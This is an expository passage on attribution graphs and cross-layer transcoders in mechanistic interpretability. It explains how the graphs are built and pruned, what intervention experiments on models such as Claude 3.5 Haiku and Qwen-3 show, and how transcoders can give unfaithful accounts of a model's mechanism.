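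The seven Copenhagen features then collapse into features at the first layer, and the average path from prompt to output in the analogy graph falls from 3.7 links to 2.3. This makes the graph easier to read but gives the CLT a different causal structure from the model's.

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 10 million features for a small 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. The largest CLT for the research model had 88 features active per token and a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5 percent. The largest for Haiku had about 235 active features per token and an error of 21.7 percent.

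### A stand-in for one prompt

Replacing every MLP in a model with its transcoder gives a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's top next-token prediction matched the original's about half the time. The test was fairly demanding because it excluded tokens that the original predicted with high confidence. Still, explaining the replacement model would often mean explaining a different prediction from the one the original made. Small errors in early layers feed into later ones and grow.

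Ameisen and colleagues therefore repair the replacement for one prompt at a time, which gives what they call the local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt, record what happens inside it, and then:

1. replace every MLP with the transcoder's features
2. fix the attention patterns and the normalization factors at their recorded values
3. add, at every layer and position, the exact difference between what the MLP produced and what the transcoder predicted.

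Before a layer's attention or MLP reads the residual stream, normalization divides the vector by a number that measures its size. That number depends on everything in the vector, so strengthening one feature slightly weakens the effect of all the others. Holding that number constant removes this interaction. Attention patterns also depend nonlinearly on the residual stream, but once the pattern is fixed, an attention head only computes weighted sums. The differences added in the third step appear in the graph as error nodes, which nobody can interpret.

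On the chosen prompt, the local replacement model has exactly the same activations and output as the original, but this isn't evidence that the features are the right ones. Any transcoder would produce the same match, even one that always predicted zero, because the third step would then add back the MLP's whole output.

Ameisen and colleagues stress that matching the original model's output on a prompt doesn't guarantee that the local replacement model uses the same mechanism. They compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere. For example, the line 6x − 9 touches the curve x² at x = 3, where both equal 9. At x = 4 the line gives 15 and the curve 16, and at x = 10 they give 51 and 100. Similarly, the two models can agree on a prompt but respond differently when someone changes a feature.

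### What an edge measures

The graph has four kinds of node: the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error nodes and the likely next tokens. A feature that is active at two positions counts as two nodes. The edge from a source feature to a target is

edge = activation of the source × weight from source to target

The weight is how much the target's input rises per unit of the source's activation, counting only routes that don't pass through another feature. These routes can run directly along the residual stream or through attention heads.

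Take a residual stream with only two dimensions, and leave attention and normalization aside. The source has an activation of 2 and the decoder vector (1, 0.5), and the target has the encoder vector (0.6, 0.8). Then

weight = 1 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.0

edge = 2 × 1.0 = 2.0

Usually other things have also written to the stream at that position. Suppose there are three more:

| Source | What it adds to the stream | Edge to the target |
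|---|---|---|
| The feature above | (2, 1) | 2.0 |
| A second feature | (−0.5, 1) | 0.5 |
| The token itself | (0.5, 0) | 0.3 |
| An error node | (0, −0.5) | −0.4 |
| Sum | (2, 1.5) | 2.4 |

The target responds to the whole vector, (2, 1.5), so its input is 2 × 0.6 + 1.5 × 0.8 = 2.4, which is also the sum of its incoming edges. In a local replacement model, every feature's input before the threshold equals the sum of its incoming edges plus a constant that comes from the biases. The third unit in the small network picked John's pattern out of (4, 3) by the same arithmetic, but here learned features take the place of John and the girl.

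The target applies its threshold after summing its inputs. If the threshold is 1, the target's activation is 2.4. Without the first feature, its input would be 0.4, which is below the threshold, so it would be off. The edges divide up the target's input exactly, but we can't tell from them alone what would happen if a source disappeared.

A CLT feature writes to several layers, so the weight of its edge to a target uses the sum of all the decoder vectors it writes before the target reads the residual stream. If a path between the two features passes through an attention head, the weight also depends on how strongly the head attends from the target's position to the source's. The edge between two features can therefore be strong on one prompt and weak on another, even when the source is equally active on both.

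Calculating the edges takes little compute. One backward pass, the procedure that normally computes gradients in training, gives every edge into one target. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) applies the method to the open Qwen-3 models, where attribution took seconds for the smallest model and a minute or two for one with 14 billion parameters.

### What one step can't do

Because a feature's input is a sum, some things are impossible in a single step. Ameisen and colleagues noticed this while studying how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Suppose a feature were active whenever two digits add up to 5, and received its input directly from the digits. Write u for the contribution of the first digit and v for that of the second. Then

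[u(1) + v(4)] + [u(2) + v(3)] = [u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)]

since both sides contain the same four terms. If the feature is active on 1 + 4 and on 2 + 3, both brackets on the left are above its threshold. At least one bracket on the right must then be above it too, so the feature is also active on 1 + 3 or on 2 + 4, and neither of those is 5. A feature for "the sum is 5" therefore needs at least one step between it and the digits.

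In the graph for 36 + 59, some features are active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and they excite features for sums that end in 5. Other paths track the rough size of the numbers, and together the paths produce 95. The step from 6 and 9 to 5 is about as close to a classical rule as anything in these graphs, but it is a single entry in an addition table and doesn't cover other pairs of digits, such as 7 and 8.

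### The graph for "DAG"

Ameisen and colleagues introduce the method with an invented organization. They gave the 18-layer model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it continued with "DAG", which is a single token for this model. Since the organization doesn't exist, the model is unlikely to have memorized its acronym. It has to take the first letters of three words and put them in order.

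The full graph is far too large to read. With around a hundred features active at each position, even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues therefore prune it:

1. They drop the signs of the edges and rescale them so that the edges into each node add up to 1. Each edge is now a share of the target's input.
2. They calculate each node's influence on the output by adding up all the paths from one to the other. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. If a "Digital" feature supplied half the input of some second feature, and that feature supplied a tenth of the input of "DAG", the path would count for a twentieth.
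3. They keep the most influential nodes, up to 80 percent of the total influence.
4. They do the same for the edges that remain, up to 98 percent.

If the matrix A holds the shares, the second step computes A + A² + A³ + …, where each power covers the paths with that number of edges. The sum always ends because edges run only forward through the model. Pruning typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges.

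The thresholds are arbitrary, as Ameisen and colleagues say, and they make a large difference to what a reader sees. For another invented acronym, IASG, they report how the graph shrinks as the threshold for nodes falls. Completeness here is roughly the share of the important nodes' input that comes from features and tokens still in the graph:

| Influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
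| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Dropping the signs also makes a feature that suppresses "DAG" count as much as one that promotes it. This is sensible for deciding what to keep, but it means the influence score doesn't measure how much a feature helped produce "DAG".

After pruning, Ameisen and colleagues label each feature by looking at the texts on which it is active and the tokens it promotes. Many features are near-duplicates. Three are active on the word "Digital", for example, but in different contexts or with different capitalization. For this prompt, only the word's initial D matters, and all three features have positive edges to the same later features. The researchers therefore merge them by hand into one "supernode".

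In the simplified graph, each of the three words starts a path. Features for "Digital" excite features that promote tokens starting with D, which Ameisen and colleagues label "say D_". Features for "Analytics" excite "say _A", for an A in second place, and features for "Group" excite the equivalent for a final G. The paths from "Digital" and "Analytics" also lead to "say DA_". All three paths lead to a "say DAG" feature, which promotes the output. The output also has direct edges from the words and from features that are active inside acronyms.

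"National" hardly appears in the graph. Its first letter is already in the prompt, but Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly influences where the model attends. The graph can't show that influence because it treats attention patterns as fixed.

This looks very much like a small program, largely because of the supernodes. "Say D_" is a group of six features that a researcher judged to be doing the same job. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, such as by clustering features with similar decoder vectors, but no automatic method covered all the groupings they needed. They also group features fairly loosely. In a graph for a prompt about the basketball player Michael Jordan, one supernode includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan. So if rules run over anything in the model, they run over the individual features, and a rule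 that relates one supernode to another is a researcher's summary.

The acronym example is also one of the method's successes. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper on Haiku, estimates that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. It adds that even in those cases, the reported discoveries cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

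### Beyond one laboratory

Anyone can now make these graphs with *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library that computes, prunes and displays them for models with up to 14 billion parameters (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025). People can also use it without code on the website Neuronpedia. In a joint report from five organizations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues counted over 7,000 graphs made there. They also report that other groups reproduced many of the original findings on small open models, and found the same uninterpretable parts and gaps.

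Training the transcoders takes the most compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for a 2-billion-parameter model would take about 210 hours to train on one H100, a high-end AI chip. One with 5 million features for a 9-billion-parameter model would take about 3,800 hours. Most open work has used per-layer transcoders, which are easier to train, though *CLT-Forge* (2026) now provides an open library for cross-layer transcoders.

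*Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) extended the method beyond text by applying it to Gemma-3-4B, an open Google model that takes both images and text. The model turns an image into 256 tokens, and the graph is then built the same way as for words. It is harder to tell what a feature on an image patch stands for, so the paper added maps of where the model's image encoder attends.

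In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) traced circuits in FLUX.1, a transformer that generates images by removing noise in several steps. They had to give each transcoder the current step as an input, and their graphs have about 10,000 nodes before positions are merged. Each graph explains only one feature at one position and one step, not a whole image. The same equations still hold, because the method doesn't depend on language and needs only parts that add their outputs to a shared stream.

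### A trace of a stand-in

An attribution graph is an exact linear account of one run of a stand-in model. It is exact because the edges into each feature, including those from error nodes, add up to the feature's input. It is linear because the transcoders absorb the MLPs' nonlinearity, and because the attention patterns and normalization factors are held fixed. Pruning the graph makes it approximate, and grouping its nodes into supernodes makes it even less exact.

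An attribution graph covers only one run, so it is more like a log of a program's execution than like the program itself. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues call graphs "execution traces" for this reason. A graph can show the steps behind one sum, such as 57 + 39, but it doesn't directly reveal the model's general method of addition. The production-system transformer that Smolensky and colleagues built illustrates the difference. Its attention checks the condition of the rule that writes K after J. A graph that fixed the attention pattern would show the rule's action, which is K moving to its new position, but not the condition.

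The most important point for the comparison with symbol systems is that the local replacement model is a stand-in for the original. Its features cause one another because researchers built it that way. One could draw a graph with exact sums for any transformer and any set of transcoders, even if the transformer made no use of features, so the graph's existence is not evidence that the original model runs on features. Researchers can, however, use the graph to make many specific predictions about the original model and test them by changing the features in it. For example, they can predict that weakening the "Digital" features will weaken "say D_" and then "DAG".

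## Do features have the effects the graphs predict?

When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the "Digital" features in their 18-layer model, the "say D_" and "say DA_" features both weakened, as the graph for "DAG" predicts. Experiments like this are the main evidence that features have causal effects in the transformer itself. But the same experiment can support several conclusions, some much stronger than others.

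### What an intervention can establish

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, separate claims that researchers often run together. Suppose a model has to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Someone might claim that:

- information about Texas is present in the model's activations
- the model uses that information
- the information has a particular role, such as determining which state's capital the model names
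- several roles are organized in a particular way, so that Dallas leads to Texas and Texas leads to Austin.

Each claim needs its own evidence. Decoding "Texas" from the activations supports only the first. If removing the information changes the answer, the model was using it, but we still know little about its role. Hu and colleagues give an example from neuroscience. Suddenly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain stops the bird from singing properly, which suggests that the region produces song. But the bird's singing recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing had impaired singing by disrupting other circuits downstream.

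To find out what a component does, researchers have to state its supposed role first, then predict what should change and what should stay the same when they alter it. To find out how the roles are organized, they also have to measure the intermediate steps. Showing that a model works like a symbol system requires both kinds of evidence, because a rule such as "If the state is Texas and the question is about its capital, say Austin" specifies both roles and their organization. Showing only that "Texas" features affect the output wouldn't establish that the model follows this rule.

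To intervene on a feature, for example by changing its activation from 2 to 0, researchers subtract twice its decoder vector from the original model's MLP output. The model's own later layers then process the altered residual stream, so the response to the change comes from the transformer. The features still come from the transcoder, and researchers use its encoders to find which later features are active.

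### Swapping Texas for California

In the best-known test, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues found signs that the model both goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin and uses an answer memorized from similar sentences. In their graph, "Dallas" features excite "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to excite "say Austin" features. The graph also contains a shortcut that skips Texas.

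The researchers labeled and grouped the features before intervening, then suppressed one group at a time in Haiku. Suppressing the "Dallas" group weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

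They also drew a graph for the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas, and took the "California" features from it. When they suppressed the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is much better evidence about the role of the "Texas" features than suppression alone, because general damage to the model would be unlikely to produce the capital of California. It also looks a lot like changing the input to a rule while leaving the rule alone. Swaps with places that aren't US states worked too, but some needed stronger activations.

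Others have since repeated the test on many prompts, because a single prompt could be a lucky choice. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) covers 100 questions of this kind, half with a US state as the middle step and half with a country. For 97 questions, an automatic procedure found a group of features for the middle step. Doubling the group's activation raised the probability of the correct answer, and setting it to zero lowered that probability.

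Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, tried every swap between the 50 states, 2,450 in all, on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. They also let attention patterns respond to the change, where Ameisen and colleagues keep them fixed. Their results for the states were:

| Features changed | Swaps that produced the new capital |
|---|---|
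| Features labeled as the city, state or capital | 72.8% |
| The most influential features in the graph, whatever their labels | 4.2% |
| Random features from the same layers | 0.7% |

The first figure comes from a somewhat lenient test. Birardi and Paulo could change the features for the city, the state, the capital or any combination of these, and they counted a swap as successful if any of the seven options worked. Many of the successes therefore don't isolate the middle step. They also amplified the new features by a factor of 20 and searched for a better factor if that failed. Still, they allowed a similar range of attempts with the random features. The low success rate of the most influential features shows that we can't tell from a high influence score which way a feature will move the answer. The same procedure succeeded in 77.8 percent of swaps between literary characters, where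 the model had to name the author of the book, but in only 18.9 percent of swaps between paintings, where it had to give the painter's first name.

The middle step can also be changed without using sparse features. *MicroLens* (2026) reports the same swap from Texas to California in another open model, Gemma-3-4B, using directions found by a different method, and the answer again changed from Austin to Sacramento. In an experiment from *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) that used no learned directions, researchers asked Qwen2.5-7B for the capital of the country that contains a given city, and replaced the model's entire state at the city's last token with the state from a prompt about a city in another country. In the earlier layers, this changed the answer to the other country's capital in 82 to 84 percent of prompts. When the replacement came from another city in the same country, the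 answer stayed the same 99 percent of the time. This intervention is less specific, because it replaces the city along with the country. Still, these results mean that a successful swap is good evidence for a middle step but rather weak evidence that sparse features are the parts the model computes with.

### Some effects come for free

Part of what these experiments confirm follows from arithmetic alone. In the earlier worked example of an edge, removing the source must lower the target's input from 2.4 to 0.4. A prediction of this kind would be just as certain to hold for two vectors picked at random, even if the transformer used neither.

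Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that when attention patterns are fixed, an experiment is nearly certain to confirm a direct edge between two features, and completely certain in some set-ups. But the original model has no unit for the target feature, only an MLP that now receives a slightly different vector. If the graph is right, this MLP should stop writing what the target feature would have written, and later features should change as a result. So if A excites B and B excites C, suppressing A will weaken B however the model works, but the effect on C tests the graph.

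The intervention method complicates this. A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, and changing its contribution at each of them during a run could count the same effect twice. Ameisen and colleagues therefore choose a range of layers, calculate in advance what the MLPs in that range should output with the feature changed, and fix their outputs at those values. Only the layers after that range can respond freely. Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's output, such as "Sacramento", because the method doesn't guarantee them.

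### Planning to say "accountant"

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen describe an experiment that separates the two kinds of effect. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should continue with "an" because the word after that will be "accountant". To choose "an" for this reason, it has to represent "accountant" before it writes the article. They count this as planning only if the representation causes the model both to produce the planned word and to prepare a context that suits it.

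Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models of five sizes on 458 descriptions of professions and objects. Only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, reliably wrote "an" where it should. In its graphs, features for the planned word excite features that promote "an". Hanna and Ameisen then set the planned-word features to zero in cases where a model had succeeded, which made it less likely to write "an" correctly. In cases where a model had failed, multiplying these features by five made it much more likely to write "an" correctly. Boosting randomly chosen features didn't help.

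There was almost no effect on words that take "a". Since "a" is much more common in English, the models may write it by default and need the planning features only to write "an".

The "accountant" feature might also promote "an" directly. Hanna and Ameisen checked this by repeating the interventions while holding all other features fixed, so that only direct effects remained. Zeroing the feature then did less harm, and boosting it hurt as often as it helped. The feature therefore promotes "an" largely through its effect on later features. This is about the best evidence so far for the kind of indirect effect a graph predicts.

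A similar test in Chinese shows that an effect can pass through steps missing from the graph. Chinese puts a measure word between a number and a noun, much as English does in "three loaves of bread", and the right one depends on the noun. On ten prompts, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the planned noun and activated those from another prompt. The model switched to the other measure word in up to 52 percent of cases. The graphs often had no feature for the specific measure word, yet holding the other features fixed roughly halved the effect. Some later MLPs evidently contributed to the effect in a way that the transcoders didn't capture.

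The evidence for planning further ahead is more mixed. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break. Suppressing them there changed the ending and the words leading up to it, while the same kind of intervention at any other position did not change the ending. When the researchers injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, the line ended with the injected word 70 percent of the time. But they found features for planned words in only about half the poems they studied.

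Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme in about 40 percent of Qwen-3's couplets by replacing the rhyme features at the end of the first line. The rest of the second line changed too, but the new words didn't lead up to the new rhyme any better than the old ones had. So the features helped choose the last word, but there was no strong evidence that the model worked backwards from it. Similar-looking features seem to play different roles in Claude and Qwen, and nobody could have known that from the features' labels.

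### Beyond the case studies

Researchers choose case studies partly because the graphs for them make sense, so Ameisen and colleagues also ran less selective tests on their 18-layer model. In one test, for 20 prompts, they removed each feature in the graph one at a time and measured how much the output changed. A feature's influence score, which adds up all its paths to the output, predicted the size of the change best, followed by its direct edge to the output and then its activation.

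*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives an extreme example of how reading only the last edges in a graph, those that run directly to the output, can pick out the wrong features. The model was asked to detect when researchers had steered its activations toward some concept, and to answer "Yes" if they had. Removing the 200 features with the strongest positive direct effects on "Yes" made no meaningful difference to how often the model detected the steering, but removing fewer than 200 features with negative direct effects cut detection from 39.5 to 10.1 percent.

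In their second test, Ameisen and colleagues removed one feature, measured how much another changed, and compared that change with the influence the graph predicted. The two measures had a rank correlation of 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph put all the pairs in the correct order and 0 that its order was no better than chance. Few pairs had a large predicted influence and no effect, or the reverse. *DifFRACT* reports similar fidelity in a related test on the image generator FLUX.1.

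A correlation of 0.72 makes the graphs a useful guide, but it is too low for anyone to rely on a particular edge. It also covers only the size of an effect, because influence scores have no sign and Ameisen and colleagues therefore ignored the sign of the measured change. Some of the pairs presumably have direct edges, for which agreement is partly built in.

The third test is the hardest because it covers the model's whole state. Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the original model and in the local replacement model, then compared all the resulting changes in later layers. One layer later, the two sets of changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means their directions are unrelated. The normalized squared error was about 0.4, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the score for predicting no change at all.

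These two numbers fit together. If the predicted change points in a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to the true one, then even a prediction of the ideal length has an error of

1 − 0.8² = 0.36

So one layer on, nearly all of the error comes from the direction of the change and very little from its size.

Further on, the predicted direction gradually becomes less accurate, and the predicted size can become very wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the size errors occur because the local replacement model keeps normalization fixed, so it lacks the damping that normalization provides in the original model. They also found that the largest dictionaries predicted direction slightly less accurately than smaller ones, although they reproduce the MLPs' outputs better.

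The Dallas swap can work so well even though predictions decay this quickly because the case studies are a much weaker test. In most of them, researchers change a whole group of features at once, try several ranges of layers, use the range with the largest effect, and check only whether later groups become more or less active. A graph could often pass such a test while getting most of the finer details wrong. Ameisen and colleagues say that their descriptions may be accurate only "at a very coarse level".

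### Why zero is often not enough

Ameisen and colleagues frequently had to push features to a negative multiple of their original activation before the output changed. If the features for a concept such as "Texas" were the model's only representation of it, setting them to zero should have been enough. In the acronym example, setting "say _A" to minus one times its usual value had only a minor effect on "DAG", and a clear effect required minus five times. Part of the reason is that "say _A" is a single feature, whereas "say D_" is a group of six.

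They suspect that the features play the roles shown in the graph but that the experiments capture those roles incompletely. Suppose the model represents Texas with a total strength of 2, and the features in the "Texas" group account for half of that. The other half might be in features left out of the group or in the error nodes. Setting the group to zero then leaves a strength of 1, which may be enough for the model to still answer "Austin". Setting the group to −1 cancels the remainder.

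The model may instead be compensating for the damage. Hu and colleagues cite findings that later components can partly compensate for a removed attention head, by amounts that vary between inputs. A weak effect could then mean that a feature matters little, or that it matters but has a backup. Backups would be consistent with a symbol system, since a program that keeps two copies of a variable still runs on its variables. It would be more of a problem if the graph were missing half of what produces the answer, because a rule over the graph's features would then be incomplete.

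Strong interventions also put the model in an unusual state. A transcoder feature's activation is never negative in normal use, so setting it to minus five times its usual value shows what the direction can do under extreme conditions, much like amplifying the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Setting features to zero gives clearer evidence. We have such evidence for Qwen's choice of "an" and for the 100 questions about capitals, and in both cases the effect was in the predicted direction.

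### Features that are off

An attribution graph has nodes only for features that are active on the prompt. This makes the graph readable, but one feature being inactive can matter as much as another being active.

The normal graph leaves out inactive features, even when suppressing them is an essential step in the computation. Lindsey and colleagues found an example when they asked Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, a name the model doesn't know. It declined to answer, and the graph showed a group of "can't answer" features, which seem to be active by default whenever a person asks the model something. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress this group, and the model answers "Basketball". The suppressed features are missing from the normal graph for the Jordan question. The researchers found them by comparing the two prompts, then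 added them to the graph by hand. That works if one already suspects what to look for. But with tens of millions of inactive features, there is no general way to find the ones that would have been active if something else hadn't suppressed them.

Most of the interventions supported this account. Activating the "known answer" features on the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Suppressing those features on the Jordan question sometimes led to answers like "Hypothetical". But activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan question did not make the model decline, as one might have expected. The interventions also generally had to be very strong to have an effect. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

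This doesn't count against rules over features, because a classical rule can have a condition such as "unless the answer is known". But it means the list of active features alone doesn't show which rule applied.

Interventions raise a related problem, because changing one feature can switch others on or off. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured how often this happens. The tests used small Pythia language models and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) rather than transcoders. Most of the SAEs were of the TopK type, which gives every feature a score, keeps a fixed number of the highest scores and sets the rest to zero. Here is an invented example of an SAE that keeps two features:

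| Feature | Score before | Activation before | Score after | Activation after | Graph's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| B | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 0 | 2.8 |
| C | 2.9 | 0 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 0 |

The intervention lowers one score by 0.2, which switches B off and C on. A standard attribution graph correctly predicts the change in score, but it keeps the set of active features fixed, so its prediction for B is badly wrong and it omits C.

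Setting one feature to zero usually changed which features were active in the next layer. This happened in 74 to 89 percent of cases, depending on the pair of SAEs. On average, the features that switched on or off accounted for 73 to 84 percent of the total squared change in activations. Li then tried a corrected graph that adds the predicted changes to all the scores and selects the top ones again. On one pair of SAEs, the median error fell from 0.739 to 0.121, where predicting no change gives an error of 1.

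The corrected graph predicted the features much better than the standard graph but predicted the model's output worse, at least on this one task and this pair of SAEs. Li put the predicted activations back into the model and measured its preference for the verb form that agrees with the subject, as in "the dogs run". The corrected graph was off by 0.285 on average, which is worse than the 0.237 error from predicting no change. The standard graph was off by 0.146.

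The SAE's error, the part of the activation it fails to reconstruct, explains this result. When C replaces B, the SAE's reconstruction jumps but the model's own activation barely changes, so the error must jump in the opposite direction. Li's experiment left the error at its old value. Much of the switching therefore happened in the SAE's description of the model rather than in the model itself. In a symbol system, replacing one symbol with another should affect what happens next, but a large part of this replacement had no effect.

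How much this problem affects attribution graphs depends on the transcoder. Li also tested a pair of SAEs with ReLU, where features rise gradually from zero instead of jumping, and the problem nearly disappeared. The standard graph's median error was only 0.075. The Qwen-3 transcoders that Hanna and Ameisen used also have ReLU. The cross-layer transcoders that Ameisen and colleagues trained use JumpReLU, where a feature jumps from zero to its threshold, so they may be more prone to the problem, but Li didn't test them.

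### How far features pass the causal test

In the successful case studies, changing the features changes what the transformer does, and changing random features rarely has the same effect. The "an" experiment also shows an effect that depends on further steps. The comparison with an unconnected thermometer therefore no longer fits these features. If the causal test requires only that some groups of features make a predictable difference to the output, they pass it.

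Fodor and Pylyshyn also required that the symbols produce the system's behavior. To show that features do this, one would want to set a single feature to zero and predict the effects several layers later, which nobody can yet do reliably. The evidence for causation is strong for groups of features and broad effects, moderate for the influence of one feature on another, and weak for exact changes many layers later. Most of this evidence comes from prompts for which the graphs already made sense.

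## Could a graph have the values right and the mechanism wrong?

It could, and researchers have built small networks in which this happens. Transcoders are trained for accuracy and sparsity, which doesn't guarantee mechanistic faithfulness, the degree to which a replacement works by the same mechanism as the original. Ameisen and colleagues note that even a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with zero error on its training data might have learned a different function from the model's, and might be badly wrong on unfamiliar inputs.

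Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) carry less of this risk because, as Olah (2025) points out in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an SAE only describes what a vector contains. Awkward SAE features make the model's computation hard to follow, but they don't give readers a false account of it. A transcoder's features also describe how the output is computed, and that description can be false.

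The clearest evidence that this happens comes from networks whose mechanism is known in advance.

### A memory the network doesn't have

Olah starts with a network that takes a list of numbers and computes the absolute value of each, using two neurons per number:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

If xᵢ is −0.4, the first neuron gives 0 and the second gives 0.4. The output for each number in the list depends only on that number. A transcoder that Olah trained on random lists learned almost exactly these neurons.

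Olah then repeated one particular list, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), so that it made up about 5 percent of the training data. The network itself stayed the same, and it treats p like any other list. But the transcoder now learned a feature that is active on p and writes p:

contribution to y = p × ReLU(λ(p · x) − b)

where λ and b are constants. Olah calls this a "datapoint feature". The transcoder still had features for the first three numbers, but they had shifted so as to stay off when the input was p.

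A simplified version with only three numbers, none of them negative, shows how this can work. The correct output is then just the input. Suppose the transcoder has four features:

- a datapoint feature with activation ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), which it adds to all three outputs
- one feature for each number, such as ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − x₃) for the first, which adds its activation to that number's output only.

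| Input | Network's output | Transcoder's output | Active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |

If nearly all the training data looks like the first two rows, this transcoder will seem almost perfect. It also incurs a lower sparsity penalty, because it needs only one feature for (1, 1, 1), where a faithful transcoder would need three. It fails completely on (1, 1, 0), but this adds little to the training loss if such inputs are rare.

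In Olah's experiments, datapoint features appeared when the amount of repetition multiplied by the strength of the sparsity penalty was high enough. Real models very likely memorize some of their training text, so a datapoint feature can also be correct, but the graph would look the same if it were incorrect.

The interventions described earlier would probably not expose the error either. To suppress the datapoint feature, a researcher would subtract its contribution, (1, 1, 1), from the original network's output. Any later layers would then respond much as the graph predicts, because (1, 1, 1) was the network's actual output. The graph is wrong about how the network produced that output, and the experiment doesn't test this because it changes nothing before the output.

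### Matching slopes as well as outputs

A small change to the input reveals the wrong mechanism. If the first number in (1, 1, 1) is raised by 0.1, the network's output becomes (1.1, 1, 1), since each number affects only its own output. The transcoder's output becomes (1.1, 1.1, 1.1), because the datapoint feature responds to the sum. So the transcoder matches the network's output at (1, 1, 1) but has different slopes around that point.

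The table of all these slopes, one for each pair of input and output, is called the Jacobian. Olah's proposed remedy is to add a term to the training loss that penalizes differences between the two tables:

‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

Calculating this in full would take an enormous amount of compute for a large model, but estimating it by comparing what the two Jacobians do to random vectors takes little. In the absolute-value model, the extra term removed the datapoint feature, although the features for the first three numbers remained slightly distorted.

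Olah presents all this as preliminary and describes two problems with it. First, a transcoder could supply the required slopes while largely evading some sparsity penalties, by learning barely active features with large weights and strongly negative biases. Second, a perfect match to the Jacobian may not be desirable. Suppose the model spreads one concept over ten neurons that also help to represent other things. When the concept is active, the Jacobian will contain one large component for the concept and nine small ones that are only by-products of the sharing, which a good transcoder should leave out.

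Researchers can also use Jacobians to check transcoders trained without this remedy, and the results are not encouraging. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues compared the Jacobians of transcoders and MLPs in the same 18-layer model that Ameisen and colleagues studied. The match seemed to get worse as the transcoders grew, even though larger transcoders predict outputs better. Some mismatch is built in, because a transcoder with 50 active features can respond to small changes in at most 50 independent directions, while an MLP can respond in many more. Their alternative replaces features with a few active linear transformations. It matched the MLP's Jacobian substantially better, but it is not always clear what those transformations do.

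*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) reports a cosine similarity of about 0.3 for the match in Gemma-3-4B. Nearly all of it came from features that closely copy a single neuron. The other features scored only about 0.05 on their own. If Olah is right about by-products, the target score isn't 1, and it isn't clear what it should be. Still, 0.05 is low enough to doubt that most of those other features describe how the MLP responds to its input.

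### Two steps become one

A datapoint feature is a false account of one layer. Cross-layer transcoders can also give a false account of how many steps a computation takes. Lange and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* with a network whose weights they set by hand. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR means that exactly one of the two is true. Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. The first layer has four neurons:

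e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a is true and b is false, e is 1 − (−1) − 1 = 1. If a and b are equal, e and f are both 0. So e + f is 1 when a XOR b is true and 0 otherwise, and g + h does the same for c and d. The second layer has one neuron:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

The sum reaches 2 only if both XORs are true, in which case i is 1. Otherwise i is 0. Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream, so there is no superposition.

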